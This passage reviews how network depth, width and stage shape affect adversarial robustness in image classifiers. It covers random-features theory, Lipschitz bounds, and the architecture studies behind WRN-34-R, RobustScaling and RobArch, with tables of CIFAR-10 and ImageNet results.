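Wang and colleagues suggest that Gao and colleagues' assumption of a nearby robust network may be false. But the setups differ in important ways. Gao and colleagues pair units so that their outputs cancel at initialization, and in Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues' network the initial output shrinks as width grows. Both analyses let the weights move further for harder datasets. In Wang and colleagues' networks, the random initial function is steep and remains as large as anything training adds. Their own experiments found that robust accuracy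 rises as the weights move further from initialization.

### Random-features regression

In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) calculated exactly how error under attack depends on size in a two-layer random-features model, which trains only its last layer. The correct output is a linear function of the input, plus noise. They let n, d and P grow in fixed proportion and trained the model adversarially against perturbations of Euclidean length ε.

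With an attack budget ε close to zero, test error was lowest with infinitely many parameters, but larger budgets reversed this. With three training points per input dimension, no noise and ε up to 0.5, error under attack was lowest at a finite size with more parameters than training points, and adding parameters beyond that increased it. With ε of 1 or more, the trained model did worse at every size than a model that always outputs zero.

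The last result is less surprising given that an attacker with ε = 1 can shift the true function's output by 1, which is the output's typical size. Without noise, even the true function then has a mean squared error of 1 under attack, the same as always predicting zero.

Hassani and Javanmard's findings are compatible with Bubeck and Sellke's law, which covers only models that fit the noise in their training data. The law doesn't imply that models should fit the noise, and a small model that doesn't can be both smooth and more accurate under attack.

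Fixing the first layer also matters, since random-features models with ordinary training stay non-robust at any size. Bombari and colleagues showed that, with common activations and high-dimensional data, these models' sensitivity to the worst perturbation grows at least like n^(1/6). On MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, sensitivity was much lower with the activation x², whose average slope is zero, than with the S-shaped activation tanh.

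Zhu and colleagues find that width helps in networks that train all their layers, and they measure sensitivity to random changes. Hassani and Javanmard instead measure prediction error under attack, which can rise for reasons that average sensitivity doesn't reflect.

### Lazy training and practical networks

Practical networks are far narrower than these theorems require. If Zhu and colleagues' formula applied to WRN-34-10, extra width would stop hurting robustness at about 34³/2, or 20,000 units. The network's widest stage has 640 channels. The comparison is again rough, since a WideResNet isn't fully connected.

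Lazy training also prevents a network from learning new features, an ability that accounts for much of what makes deep networks useful. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) explains that this happens because the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how much a training step on one image changes the output on another, stays fixed.

In practice, the kernel changes during only part of adversarial training. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) found that it changes at first and then becomes fairly static, sooner than one might expect given that the attacker keeps altering the data. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) found that, on CIFAR-10, the kernel changed quickly at the start, stayed almost fixed from about epoch 10 to epoch 100, and changed sharply again when the learning rate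 dropped. For most of those epochs the network behaved much like a lazy one, but with a kernel it had learned, whereas the theorems use the kernel of the random starting weights.

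## Where to place capacity among the stages of a residual network

Theorems about width and depth mostly describe networks whose hidden layers all have the same width. The three stages of a WideResNet differ in width, and the last holds about three quarters of the parameters. Huang and colleagues varied the depth and width of each stage separately in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They found that shrinking the last stage made adversarially trained networks more robust, even though it removed many of the parameters.

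### The grid of 125 depth settings

WRN-34-10 has five residual blocks in each of its three stages. Huang and colleagues varied the number in each stage among 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which gave 125 networks. They trained every network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training, using PGD-10 and a budget of 8/255, and tested it with PGD-20. The table lists the five most robust networks and the standard WRN-34-10.

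| Blocks in each stage | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-7-1 | 22.19 million | 86.84% | 54.03% |
| 9-9-1 | 25.88 million | 86.90% | 53.65% |
| 7-9-3 | 39.71 million | 86.91% | 53.16% |
| 7-7-1 | 21.27 million | 87.01% | 52.97% |
| 7-5-1 | 17.58 million | 86.82% | 52.93% |
| 5-5-5 (standard) | 46.16 million | 87.06% | 51.43% |

The standard network ranked 45th. The best network, 9-7-1, has two more blocks but about half the parameters, because blocks in the last stage are so large. Removing four of them saves 29.5 million parameters, and the six extra blocks in the earlier stages add only 5.5 million.

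The number of parameters predicted robustness poorly. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy varied by about six points, and networks with more than 80 million were less robust than some of these. Nearly all the networks with a robust accuracy of 50% or less had only one block in the first or second stage. When Huang and colleagues changed one stage at a time and kept the other two at five blocks, removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robust accuracy, and removing them from the last stage raised it.

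Extra computation doesn't explain the improvement. A block takes about the same number of FLOPs in every stage, so a network's total is roughly proportional to its number of blocks. The 9-7-1 network needs about 14% more FLOPs than the standard one, but the 7-5-1 network needs about 14% fewer than the standard one and is still 1.5 points more robust.

Clean accuracy is almost the same in all six networks, but the share of correct predictions that remain correct under attack differs. It is 62.2% in the 9-7-1 network and 59.1% in the standard one. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues, by contrast, wider networks were more robust mainly because they classified more clean images correctly.

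The exact order of the top five is less certain, because choosing the best of 125 networks by test accuracy favours lucky runs. Huang and colleagues' standard network scores 51.43% in this comparison and 52.04% in their width experiments, which suggests how much runs can vary.

### Narrowing the last stage

For width, Huang and colleagues skipped the full grid. They kept five blocks per stage and reduced the widening factor of one stage at a time from 10 to 8, 6, 4 and 2. These are the results for the last stage:

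| Widening factors | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10 | 46.16 million | 87.13% | 52.04% |
| 10-10-8 | 33.80 million | 87.17% | 52.62% |
| 10-10-6 | 24.10 million | 86.80% | 53.57% |
| 10-10-4 | 17.05 million | 87.03% | 54.28% |
| 10-10-2 | 12.66 million | 86.79% | 53.95% |

At 10-10-4, the last stage has 256 channels instead of 640. The network is about as robust as 9-7-1 but has fewer parameters. It needs about 4.8 billion FLOPs, compared with 6.7 billion for the standard network and 7.6 billion for 9-7-1, because narrowing shrinks the last stage without adding blocks elsewhere.

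Narrowing either of the first two stages reduced robustness until the width factor reached 4, and a further cut to 2 made little difference. Huang and colleagues report that the same cut in the last stage reduces robustness, but the drop is only 0.33 points, about half the difference between the two results for the standard network.

The last stage can also be too small. A network without it scored about two points lower than WRN-34-10. A network whose last stage had one block and a widening factor of 2 scored about 52%, the same as WRN-34-10, with roughly 70% fewer parameters.

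Huang and colleagues then tried all 25 combinations of the five best depth settings with the five widths in the table. None was more robust than 10-10-4 with the original five blocks per stage. The depth and width changes both remove capacity from the last stage, which is probably why their benefits don't add up. Many combinations also need more computation, since the best depth settings add blocks to the early stages.

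### Diminishing returns from scaling the 10-10-4 shape

Huang and colleagues multiplied all three widening factors by the same number to see whether making the network larger still helps once its shape is better. They again used ordinary adversarial training and PGD-20.

| Widening factors | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-2.5-1 | 1.07 million | 80.61% | 50.90% |
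| 5-5-2 | 4.27 million | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 10-10-4 | 17.05 million | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 15-15-6 | 38.33 million | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 20-20-8 | 68.12 million | 88.12% | 55.35% |

The 5-5-2 network has less than a tenth of the parameters of the standard WRN-34-10 but is two points more robust. Beyond that size, robustness rises slowly, with successive fourfold increases in parameters adding 3.17, 0.92 and 0.36 points. The last gain is too small to be sure of, because the scores for 10-10-4 in the width experiments (54.28%) and here (54.99%) differ by more than that.

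Clean accuracy keeps rising for longer, by 3.70, 2.69 and 1.12 points over the same steps. The share of correct predictions that survive the attack stays close to 63% at every size, so for networks of this shape, extra size improves robust accuracy only by improving clean accuracy. By contrast, shrinking the last stage leaves clean accuracy about the same but raises the surviving share from 59.7% to 62.4%.

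### WRN-34-R at equal parameters and at equal compute

Huang and colleagues named the 20-20-8 network WRN-34-R. Its three stages have 320, 640 and 512 channels, so the last is narrower than the middle one. They compared it with WRN-34-12, a standard network of similar size with 192, 384 and 768 channels. The last stage holds about 76% of the parameters in WRN-34-12 and about 36% in WRN-34-R.

The comparison covered several training methods, including MART, a variant of adversarial training that emphasizes misclassified images, and robust self-training (RST), which uses 500,000 additional images. In each case, the table gives results for the saved version with the highest PGD-20 accuracy.

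| Dataset and training | PGD-20, WRN-34-12 | PGD-20, WRN-34-R | AutoAttack, WRN-34-12 | AutoAttack, WRN-34-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 53.09% | 55.35% | 49.18% | 50.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 56.01% | 57.66% | 51.83% | 53.46% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 57.95% | 59.13% | 51.21% | 52.48% |
| CIFAR-10, RST | 65.56% | 66.51% | 60.96% | 61.56% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 27.61% | 29.02% | 24.42% | 25.20% |
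| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 29.48% | 29.92% | 24.85% | 25.23% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 32.43% | 34.12% | 26.92% | 28.63% |

WRN-34-R is ahead in every row, but its lead depends on the attack. With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it leads by 2.26 points under PGD-20 and 0.85 under AutoAttack. The grid and width experiments used only PGD-20, so their improvements may also be smaller under AutoAttack.

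The two networks are matched in parameter count, but WRN-34-R needs about twice as many FLOPs. Huang, Lu and colleagues later retrained both with TRADES, using three random seeds for each, and included WRN-46-14, a standard network with about the same compute as WRN-34-R.

| Network | Parameters | FLOPs | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 million | 9.6 billion | 51.97% | 25.47% |
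| WRN-34-R | 68.1 million | 19.1 billion | 53.23% | 26.31% |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 million | 18.6 billion | 52.63% | 26.28% |

At equal parameters, WRN-34-R leads by 1.26 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on CIFAR-100. At nearly equal compute, its lead falls to 0.60 points on CIFAR-10 and disappears on CIFAR-100, although WRN-34-R has only about half the parameters. WRN-46-14 is also deeper, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the channels are placed.

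The smaller 10-10-4 network is better evidence for shrinking the last stage, because it beats WRN-34-10 with fewer parameters and less computation. But Huang and colleagues tested only the scaled-up version with AutoAttack.

They present reshaping as an alternative to the larger λ that Wu and colleagues recommend for wide networks. With an adjusted λ, Wu and colleagues' WRN-34-10 reached 54.73% under AutoAttack, higher than the 53.46% of the larger WRN-34-R trained with TRADES. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different learning-rate schedules, but some of the benefit of reshaping might disappear if both networks had a well-chosen λ.

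### Transfer to other networks and attacks

Huang and colleagues applied the same rule to three other designs by cutting the last stage to 40% of its usual width, without enlarging the rest. The designs were VGG-11, a convolutional network without residual connections; DenseNet-121, a densely connected network; and a network found by DARTS, an automated search method. They trained all three on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training.

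| Network | Parameters, before and after | PGD-20, before and after | AutoAttack, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 9.23 and 5.83 million | 45.46% and 45.97% | 39.84% and 40.65% |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.96 and 6.00 million | 54.79% and 55.16% | 50.34% and 50.54% |
| DARTS | 6.58 and 2.53 million | 54.23% and 55.01% | 49.98% and 50.54% |

The gains are small, and the 0.20-point gain for DenseNet-121 under AutoAttack could easily be noise. The DARTS result is also doubtful. Its AutoAttack and Carlini–Wagner figures after reshaping are identical to those for DenseNet-121 at both the best and the final checkpoint, which looks like a copying error. The finding that the last stage could lose most of its parameters without reducing robustness is more secure.

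On CIFAR-100, WRN-34-R lost its advantage under the Carlini–Wagner attack, scoring 0.3 to 0.7 points lower than WRN-34-12 with all three training methods. Huang and colleagues attribute this to their use of a faster, weaker version of the attack. This is plausible because, after ordinary adversarial training, WRN-34-12 had 42.02% accuracy under that version and 24.42% under AutoAttack.

WRN-34-R was also more accurate under attacks transferred from an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, but its lead was usually about the same as on clean images. With ordinary adversarial training, for example, it was 0.95 points in both cases.

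On ImageNet, narrowing the last stage of a ResNet-50 and then scaling the network back up to its original number of parameters raised accuracy under PGD-10 at ε = 4/255 from 30.48% to 31.14%. In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) also found that a shallow last stage helps on ImageNet. Huang, Lu and colleagues again found better results with a small third stage in their larger grids on CIFAR-10.

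### The Lipschitz bound for random weights

Huang and colleagues' explanation is that large networks can be steeper, and that shrinking the last stage limits this steepness with little loss of capacity. Their argument starts from the spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen an input vector. ReLU units can't enlarge a change in their input, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of all its layers' spectral norms.

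If the weights are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ, random matrix theory gives an estimate of each norm. For a network with such weights, the expected Lipschitz constant is at most

the product over all layers of (√h_in + √h_out) · σ

where h_in and h_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs of a layer. With 100 of each and σ = 0.1, a layer contributes a factor of (10 + 10) × 0.1 = 2, so ten layers give 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Widening every layer to 400 raises the factor to 4, and ten layers then give about a million. Keeping the width at 100 and using twenty layers also gives about a million. Zhou and Schoellig (2019), in *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures*, had earlier estimated the Lipschitz constants of random Gaussian networks to measure how complex a function they could express, so a large value can indicate useful capacity as well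 as fragility.

This bound predicts roughly equal benefits from narrowing any of the three stages, so it can't explain why only narrowing the last one helped in the experiments. The bound is a product of one factor per layer, and reducing a stage's widening factor from 10 to 4 multiplies nearly every layer's factor in that stage by √0.4, or about 0.63, whichever stage it is. Huang and colleagues' version for convolutions also takes the size of the feature maps into account, but the proportional reduction is the same.

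The predicted growth with width also depends on keeping σ fixed. Under He initialization, σ is √(2/h) for a layer with h inputs. If the layer also has h outputs, its factor is 2√h × √(2/h), which is about 2.8 at every width.

The theorem doesn't account for how training changes the weights. Huang and colleagues plotted the weights of three convolutions in an adversarially trained WRN-34-10 to support the Gaussian assumption. But a bell-shaped plot doesn't show that the weights are independent, and training adjusts all of them together. Even at initialization, the matrix for a convolution repeats the same few weights at many positions and has zeros almost everywhere else, so its entries aren't independent.

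Khromov and Singh's measurements showed that the product of norms can also be far too high a bound for trained networks. One reason, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), is that the bound allows for any activation that doesn't enlarge a change in its input, so it doesn't use the particular shape of ReLU.

### Steepness measured block by block

Huang and colleagues also measured steepness directly, using what they call the empirical Lipschitz constant:

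the average over test images x of [ the maximum over x′ of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞ ]

PGD-20 searches for the perturbed image x′ within the budget. The numerator adds up the changes in all the outputs, and the denominator is the largest change to any pixel value. If the constant is 250, for example, an attack that uses the full budget of 8/255 typically changes the ten class scores by a total of about 7.8. Replacing f with a block's output gives the steepness of the network up to that block.

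Huang and colleagues found that shrinking the last stage lowered the Lipschitz constant of the whole network and made its predictions more stable under attack, especially when they reduced width instead of depth. WRN-34-R had a higher Lipschitz constant than WRN-34-12 in the first two stages but a lower one in the last stage and overall.

The results for the earlier stages fit this explanation less well. Narrowing the first stage from a width factor of 10 to 4 lowered the Lipschitz constants of the blocks in that stage but not that of the whole network. Narrowing the second stage lowered the constant of the whole network, but clean accuracy, stability and robust accuracy didn't improve. A lower measured Lipschitz constant is therefore not enough to make a network more robust. Huang and colleagues note that their theory considers only neighbouring layers, and they conjecture that the last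 stage matters most because it is closest to the output.

The constants for individual blocks are hard to compare because the measure adds up changes over every value in a block's output, and output sizes differ. In WRN-34-10, a block outputs 163,840 values in the first stage, 81,920 in the second and 40,960 in the third. The constant fell at each transition between stages, and at least part of that drop may be due to the smaller number of values. A stage with 60% fewer channels also has 60% fewer changes to add up. The constant for the whole network avoids this problem because there are always ten class scores, but like other Lipschitz constants it still depends on the scale of the outputs.

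### Overfitting, experts and growth during training

A smaller last stage might instead help by reducing robust overfitting, since most of the parameters are there, but the results don't consistently support this. By the end of ordinary adversarial training, PGD-20 accuracy had fallen from its best value by 4.3 points in WRN-34-R and 3.2 in WRN-34-12. With TRADES, it had fallen by 2.5 and 3.0 points, respectively. However, both networks are large, and Huang and colleagues don't report the same comparison for 10-10-4.

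Extra parameters in the last stage don't always reduce robustness. *Robust Experts* (Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues, 2025) replaced a residual block with a mixture-of-experts layer, which contains several alternative versions of the block and a gate that chooses one or a few of them for each image. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the best place for this layer was the last block of the last stage, where it improved accuracy under both PGD-20 and AutoPGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack. Robustness increased with the number of experts up to about eight, then declined.

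The experiment added capacity only to the two deepest stages, so it doesn't show whether extra capacity would have helped more near the input. The added capacity also differs in type, because each image passes through only a few of the experts. When one common method of balancing the gate failed and most images went to the same few experts, some single experts were even more robust than the complete layer. A network that runs one expert uses no more parameters per image than the original ResNet-18, so the improvement can't come only from a larger network.

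How a network reaches its final shape may matter more than the shape itself. *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou et al., 2026) began adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a smaller version of ResNet-18 and added channels inside its blocks during training. The version that used a score to choose which blocks to grow ended with about the same FLOPs as a standard ResNet-18 and 21.4% fewer parameters. It reached 56.94% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 51.70% for the standard network. A version that grew in a fixed order and ended as an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 56.52%, so choosing where to put the capacity added only about 0.4 points. The other 4.8 points can't all be due to growth, because the method also smooths the loss with respect to the weights, while the baseline uses standard adversarial training without this smoothing.

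## Rules for scaling depth and width together

In 2021, Huang, Wang and colleagues found no combination of depth and width changes that beat the 10-10-4 network, which left open how to divide a larger computing budget between layers and channels. Compound scaling rules, which are formulas for dividing it, work well in ordinary training. In 2022, Huang, Lu and colleagues proposed one for adversarial training, called RobustScaling.

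### Stage ratios from 855 networks

Huang, Lu and colleagues first studied depth and width separately on CIFAR-10. For depth, they tried 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 11 blocks in each of the three stages, which gives 7³ = 343 networks with between 16 and 70 layers. For width, they used widening factors of 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 and 20 in each stage, which gives 8³ = 512 networks. They trained all 855 networks against 10-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255 and ranked them by accuracy under 40 steps of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

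Huang, Lu and colleagues report no substantial correlation between network size and robustness, but in their plots only the correlation for width is really weak. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the larger of any two networks is always more robust and 0 if it is more robust half the time. The plots in the published version give 0.561 for depth and 0.220 for width. Ignoring ties, this means the deeper of two networks was more robust about 78% of the time, and the wider one about 61% of the time.

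Networks with the same number of FLOPs still differed considerably in robustness, depending on how they distributed their blocks or channels. To find the best distribution, Huang, Lu and colleagues grouped the networks by total depth or total width and averaged the shapes of the most robust ones in each group. The averages were close to these ratios:

- **Blocks:** 2:2:1 across the three stages.
- **Widening factors:** 2:2.5:1.

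The least robust networks had many blocks in the last stage, or had a wide last stage and a narrow second one.

Widening factors of 2:2.5:1 give channel counts in the ratio 1:2.5:2, compared with 1:2:4 in a standard WideResNet and 1:2:1.6 in the 10-10-4 network. Relative to the first stage, the networks from both studies therefore have a narrower last stage than the standard WideResNet, and RobustScaling also makes the middle stage somewhat wider.

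### The share of depth at a fixed number of FLOPs

Once the stage ratios are fixed, only the total depth and total width remain to be chosen, and under a fixed FLOP budget, choosing one determines the other. In any stage, D blocks with widening factor W take about 4.7 million × D × W² FLOPs. Halving a stage's width therefore allows four times as many blocks with the same FLOPs and number of parameters.

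Huang, Lu and colleagues describe the balance by the share of depth:

share of depth = total blocks / (total blocks + total of the widening factors)

WRN-34-10 has 15 blocks and widening factors that add up to 30, so blocks make up 15/45, or 0.33, of the combined total. Experiments varied this share from 0.3 to almost 0.95 at budgets of 5 billion and 20 billion FLOPs. At both budgets, robust accuracy rose until the share reached about 0.7 and then fell quickly. A share of 0.7 means seven blocks for every three units of widening factor, which is the 7:3 rule.

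Standard WideResNets are near the shallow end of the tested range, with a share of 0.29 for WRN-28-10 and 0.41 for WRN-70-16. Robustness varies moderately across the range, by roughly three points at the smaller budget and two at the larger one. Hu and colleagues' certified networks on ImageNet also did best at an intermediate depth, although they differ in almost every other respect.

### The rule at 5 billion FLOPs

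The stage ratios and the 7:3 rule together determine a network for any budget. For 5 billion FLOPs, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Call the total width s. The 7:3 rule makes the total depth 7s/3.
2. Split both according to the stage ratios. The widening factors are 0.36s, 0.45s and 0.18s, and the stages have 0.93s, 0.93s and 0.47s blocks.
3. Multiply each stage's depth by the square of its widening factor and add the results. This gives about 0.33s³.
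4. Solve 4.7 million × 0.33s³ = 5 billion. The answer is about 14.7, which rounds to a total width of 15 and a total depth of 35.
5. Divide 35 blocks in the ratio 2:2:1 to get 14, 14 and 7. Divide 15 in the ratio 2:2.5:1 to get 5.5, 6.8 and 2.7, which become widening factors of 5, 7 and 3.

The resulting network, WRN-A1, has 80, 224 and 192 channels in its three stages and about 19 million parameters. The second stage accounts for about 62% of the computation and the last stage for only 6%, whereas a standard WideResNet divides computation equally among its three stages.

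Compute grows with s³, so eight times as much is enough to double both depth and width. The table lists the networks for four compute budgets, along with two standard networks for comparison.

| Network | FLOPs | Blocks per stage | Widening factors | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-A1 | 5 billion | 14-14-7 | 5-7-3 | 0.70 |
| WRN-A2 | 10 billion | 17-17-8 | 7-9-4 | 0.68 |
| WRN-A3 | 20 billion | 22-22-11 | 8-11-5 | 0.70 |
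| WRN-A4 | 40 billion | 27-28-13 | 10-14-6 | 0.69 |
| WRN-28-10 | 5.2 billion | 4-4-4 | 10-10-10 | 0.29 |
| WRN-70-16 | 38.8 billion | 11-11-11 | 16-16-16 | 0.41 |

The 7:3 ratio depends on its units, which are blocks of two convolutions for depth and multiples of 16 first-stage channels for width. For the same networks, the ratio would be 14:3 if we counted convolutions instead of blocks, or 7:6 if the base width were 8 channels instead of 16. The ratio therefore can't be applied to a network with different blocks or a different base width without a new search.

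The rule also implies that depth and width should grow at the same rate, whatever units are used. The evidence is that the peak is similar at two budgets that differ by a factor of four.

Networks with equal FLOPs can still differ in the memory and time they need for training. WRN-A1 computes about 1.8 times as many intermediate values per image as WRN-28-10, and these values have to stay in memory to calculate gradients. WRN-A1 also has to compute its 74 layers one after another.

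### Gains from the shape and gains from the block

WRN-A1 uses the same kind of block as a standard WideResNet, so any difference between them comes from their depth and width. Huang, Lu and colleagues found WRN-A1 more robust than WRN-70-16, with about a fourteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the FLOPs. The two networks are almost equally deep, with 35 blocks in WRN-A1 and 33 in WRN-70-16, so the comparison mainly shows that WRN-70-16 is much wider than it needs to be under this training method.

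WRN-70-16 is a weak baseline for its size. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy is 52.80%, only 1.1 points higher than the 51.66% of WRN-28-10, though it has seven times as many parameters. This small gain partly reflects the training method, which was TRADES for 100 epochs. Huang, Lu and colleagues also quote results from Rebuffi and colleagues, who used a stronger method with more data augmentation. With that method, WRN-28-10 reached 57.50% and WRN-70-16 reached 60.07%, a gain of 2.6 points.

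RobustResNets, which combine the new shape with a redesigned residual block, give the best results. The table compares them with standard networks of similar FLOPs, all trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10.

| Standard network | Parameters | AutoAttack | RobustResNet | Parameters | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 51.66% | A1 | 19.2 million | 54.42% |
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 million | 51.97% | A2 | 39.0 million | 55.49% |
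| WRN-46-14 | 128 million | 52.63% | A3 | 75.9 million | 55.84% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 52.80% | A4 | 147 million | 56.29% |

A4's 3.5-point lead over WRN-70-16 reflects both RobustScaling and a new block. When Huang, Lu and colleagues put the new block into a network with the shape of WRN-70-16, accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack rose from 54.52% to 57.78%. A4, which also has the RobustScaling shape, scores 57.90%, only 0.12 points more. Under PGD-20 it scores slightly less, 60.26% compared with 60.48%. So at 40 billion FLOPs, for networks that already have the new block, the RobustScaling shape saves parameters (147 million instead of 270 million) but adds almost nothing to robustness.

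At 5 billion FLOPs, the shape matters more than the block. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, WRN-28-10 scores 53.15% and RobustResNet-A1 scores 55.72%, a difference of 2.6 points. WRN-A1, which has the new shape and the old block, must score above WRN-70-16's 54.52%. The new shape therefore accounts for at least 1.4 of the 2.6 points, and the new block for at most 1.2.

Huang, Lu and colleagues estimate that, under AutoAttack, the shape alone adds about 2.5 points, the block alone about 3, and both together at least 3.5, so the two gains overlap. They also find that scaling depth and width together works better than scaling either alone. For a small network under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the compound rule scored about two points higher than a rule that redistributes and scales only depth, and about one point higher than the corresponding rule for width.

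The new design's advantage also depends on the training method. Under PGD-20, RobustResNet-A1 leads WRN-28-10 by 5.2 points with ordinary adversarial training, 2.8 with TRADES and 1.7 with MART.

### RobArch and four-stage networks

Networks for ImageNet usually have four stages instead of three, so the ratios above don't apply to them directly. The common starting point is ResNet-50, which has 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks in its four stages. Each block has a 3×3 convolution between two 1×1 convolutions, and the 3×3 convolutions have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels in successive stages.

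In *RobArch*, Peng and colleagues searched for better network shapes at a fixed size of about 26 million parameters, the same as ResNet-50. Full adversarial training on ImageNet is too slow for this search, so they used Fast-AT, which trains for 15 epochs on examples from a single-step attack. They kept ResNet-50's widths and tried 36 depth settings. The table shows some of the results, using PGD-10 attacks with a budget of 4/255.

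| Blocks per stage | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-4-6-3 (ResNet-50) | 25.6 million | 56.09% | 30.43% |
| 5-8-13-1 | 25.7 million | 57.35% | 33.33% |
| 2-9-13-1 | 25.8 million | 57.89% | 32.84% |
| 3-24-5-2 | 25.6 million | 57.41% | 32.65% |
| 1-1-15-1 | 25.7 million | 55.74% | 31.45% |
| 1-4-2-4 | 25.4 million | 52.46% | 28.80% |
| 3-22-16 (three stages) | 25.8 million | 56.77% | 33.24% |

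The most robust four-stage network, 5-8-13-1, has more blocks in each successive stage until the last, which has only one. Peng and colleagues recommend this pattern in general, with the third stage more than three times as deep as the fourth. They found five-stage networks less robust and the one six-stage network they tried much worse, at 20.00%. The best three-stage network, which has no low-resolution last stage, comes within 0.1 points of 5-8-13-1.

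The number of parameters stays the same because blocks in the last stage are much larger than those in earlier stages. Each has about 4.5 million parameters, compared with 1.1 million in the third stage, 0.28 million in the second and 0.07 million in the first. Removing two last-stage blocks frees 8.9 million parameters, enough for seven more blocks in the third stage, four in the second and two in the first.

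The 5-8-13-1 network has 27 blocks to ResNet-50's 16, and a ResNet-50 block needs about the same number of FLOPs in every stage, so the blocks of 5-8-13-1 do about 1.7 times as much arithmetic. This extra computation could explain much of the gain. ResNet-101, which has 33 blocks and 45 million parameters, scores 33.90% with the same training. Linear interpolation between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 gives a score of about 32.7% for 27 blocks, which is 2.3 points above ResNet-50, while 5-8-13-1 is 2.9 points above ResNet-50. This estimate is rough because ResNet-101 also has more parameters, but it suggests that the new shape saves parameters more than it saves computation.

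### More layers or more channels on ImageNet

Peng and colleagues then made the networks deeper and narrower, keeping the proportions 5:8:13:1 and the total of 26 million parameters. Robustness rose until training failed through catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on single-step examples learns to resist only the single-step attack and suddenly loses its robustness to stronger ones.

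Before that point, the deeper of the two best networks was already 0.49 points worse at a budget of 8/255, though it was 0.10 points better at 2/255 and 4/255. Catastrophic overfitting comes from the fast training method, so networks trained against PGD might benefit from more depth than these results suggest. But overfitting of this kind can't be the only reason for a limit on useful depth, because the CIFAR-10 search trained against 10-step PGD, and robustness there also fell once the share of depth passed 0.7.

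At larger sizes, the better choice alternated between depth and width. These networks also include the improved block components from *RobArch*, but the networks within each comparison have the same components.

| Parameters | Change | Blocks per stage | Accuracy under PGD-10, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 million | starting point | 5-8-13-1 | 39.88% |
| 46 million | deeper | 7-11-18-1 | 42.06% |
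| 46 million | wider only | 5-8-13-1 | 41.43% |
| 104 million | 7-11-18-1, made wider | 7-11-18-1 | 43.81% |
| 104 million | deeper again | 8-13-21-2 | 43.09% |
| 104 million | deeper still | 10-16-26-2 | 42.85% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that adding depth is the most effective way to scale up until its benefit saturates, after which adding width is better. Their evidence for saturation is weaker than it looks because both of the deepest networks have a second block in the last stage, where a block adds the most parameters and, by their own rule, helps the least. A fairer test would have kept a single block in that stage.

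### The width-to-depth ratio

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, turned the preference for deep, narrow networks into a single number that works for any number of stages. For each stage except the last, divide the number of channels in its 3×3 convolutions by its number of blocks. The width-to-depth ratio is the average of the results:

ratio = (W₁/D₁ + W₂/D₂ + … + Wₙ₋₁/Dₙ₋₁) / (n − 1)

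Here n is the number of stages, not the number of training points. The formula leaves out the last stage because reducing its capacity improves robustness.

For ResNet-50, the first three stages give 64/3 = 21.3, 128/4 = 32 and 256/6 = 42.7. Their average is 32.

To find the best width-to-depth ratio, Peng and colleagues trained randomly chosen networks on ImageNet with three to six stages, up to 60 blocks per stage and up to 1,000 channels. Clean and robust accuracy both tended to fall as the ratio rose, but training became unstable when the ratio was close to zero. They took the most accurate tenth of the networks under each attack budget and found that these groups shared a range of ratios from 7.5 to 13.5, well below ResNet-50's 32.

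They then changed ResNet-50's depths to 5-8-13-1 and its listed widths to 36, 72, 140 and 270, which gives a ratio of 9.0. The parameter count stayed at about 26 million.

| Test | ResNet-50 | New depth and width | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 56.05% | 57.85% | 1.80 |
| PGD-10, ε = 2/255 | 42.81% | 45.90% | 3.09 |
| PGD-10, ε = 4/255 | 30.59% | 33.87% | 3.28 |
| PGD-10, ε = 8/255 | 12.62% | 15.27% | 2.65 |

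Each figure is an average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.26 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. But the results don't independently confirm *RobArch*, because the same research group carried out both studies and the final networks in the two papers have the same depths, parameter counts and ImageNet scores.

After full adversarial training, the final 26-million-parameter network reaches 44.14% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 34.96% for ResNet-50. Most of this 9.2-point lead probably comes from changes other than depth and width. When Peng and colleagues added the changes one at a time in their Fast-AT experiments, depth and width contributed 3.3 of the 9.1 points gained.

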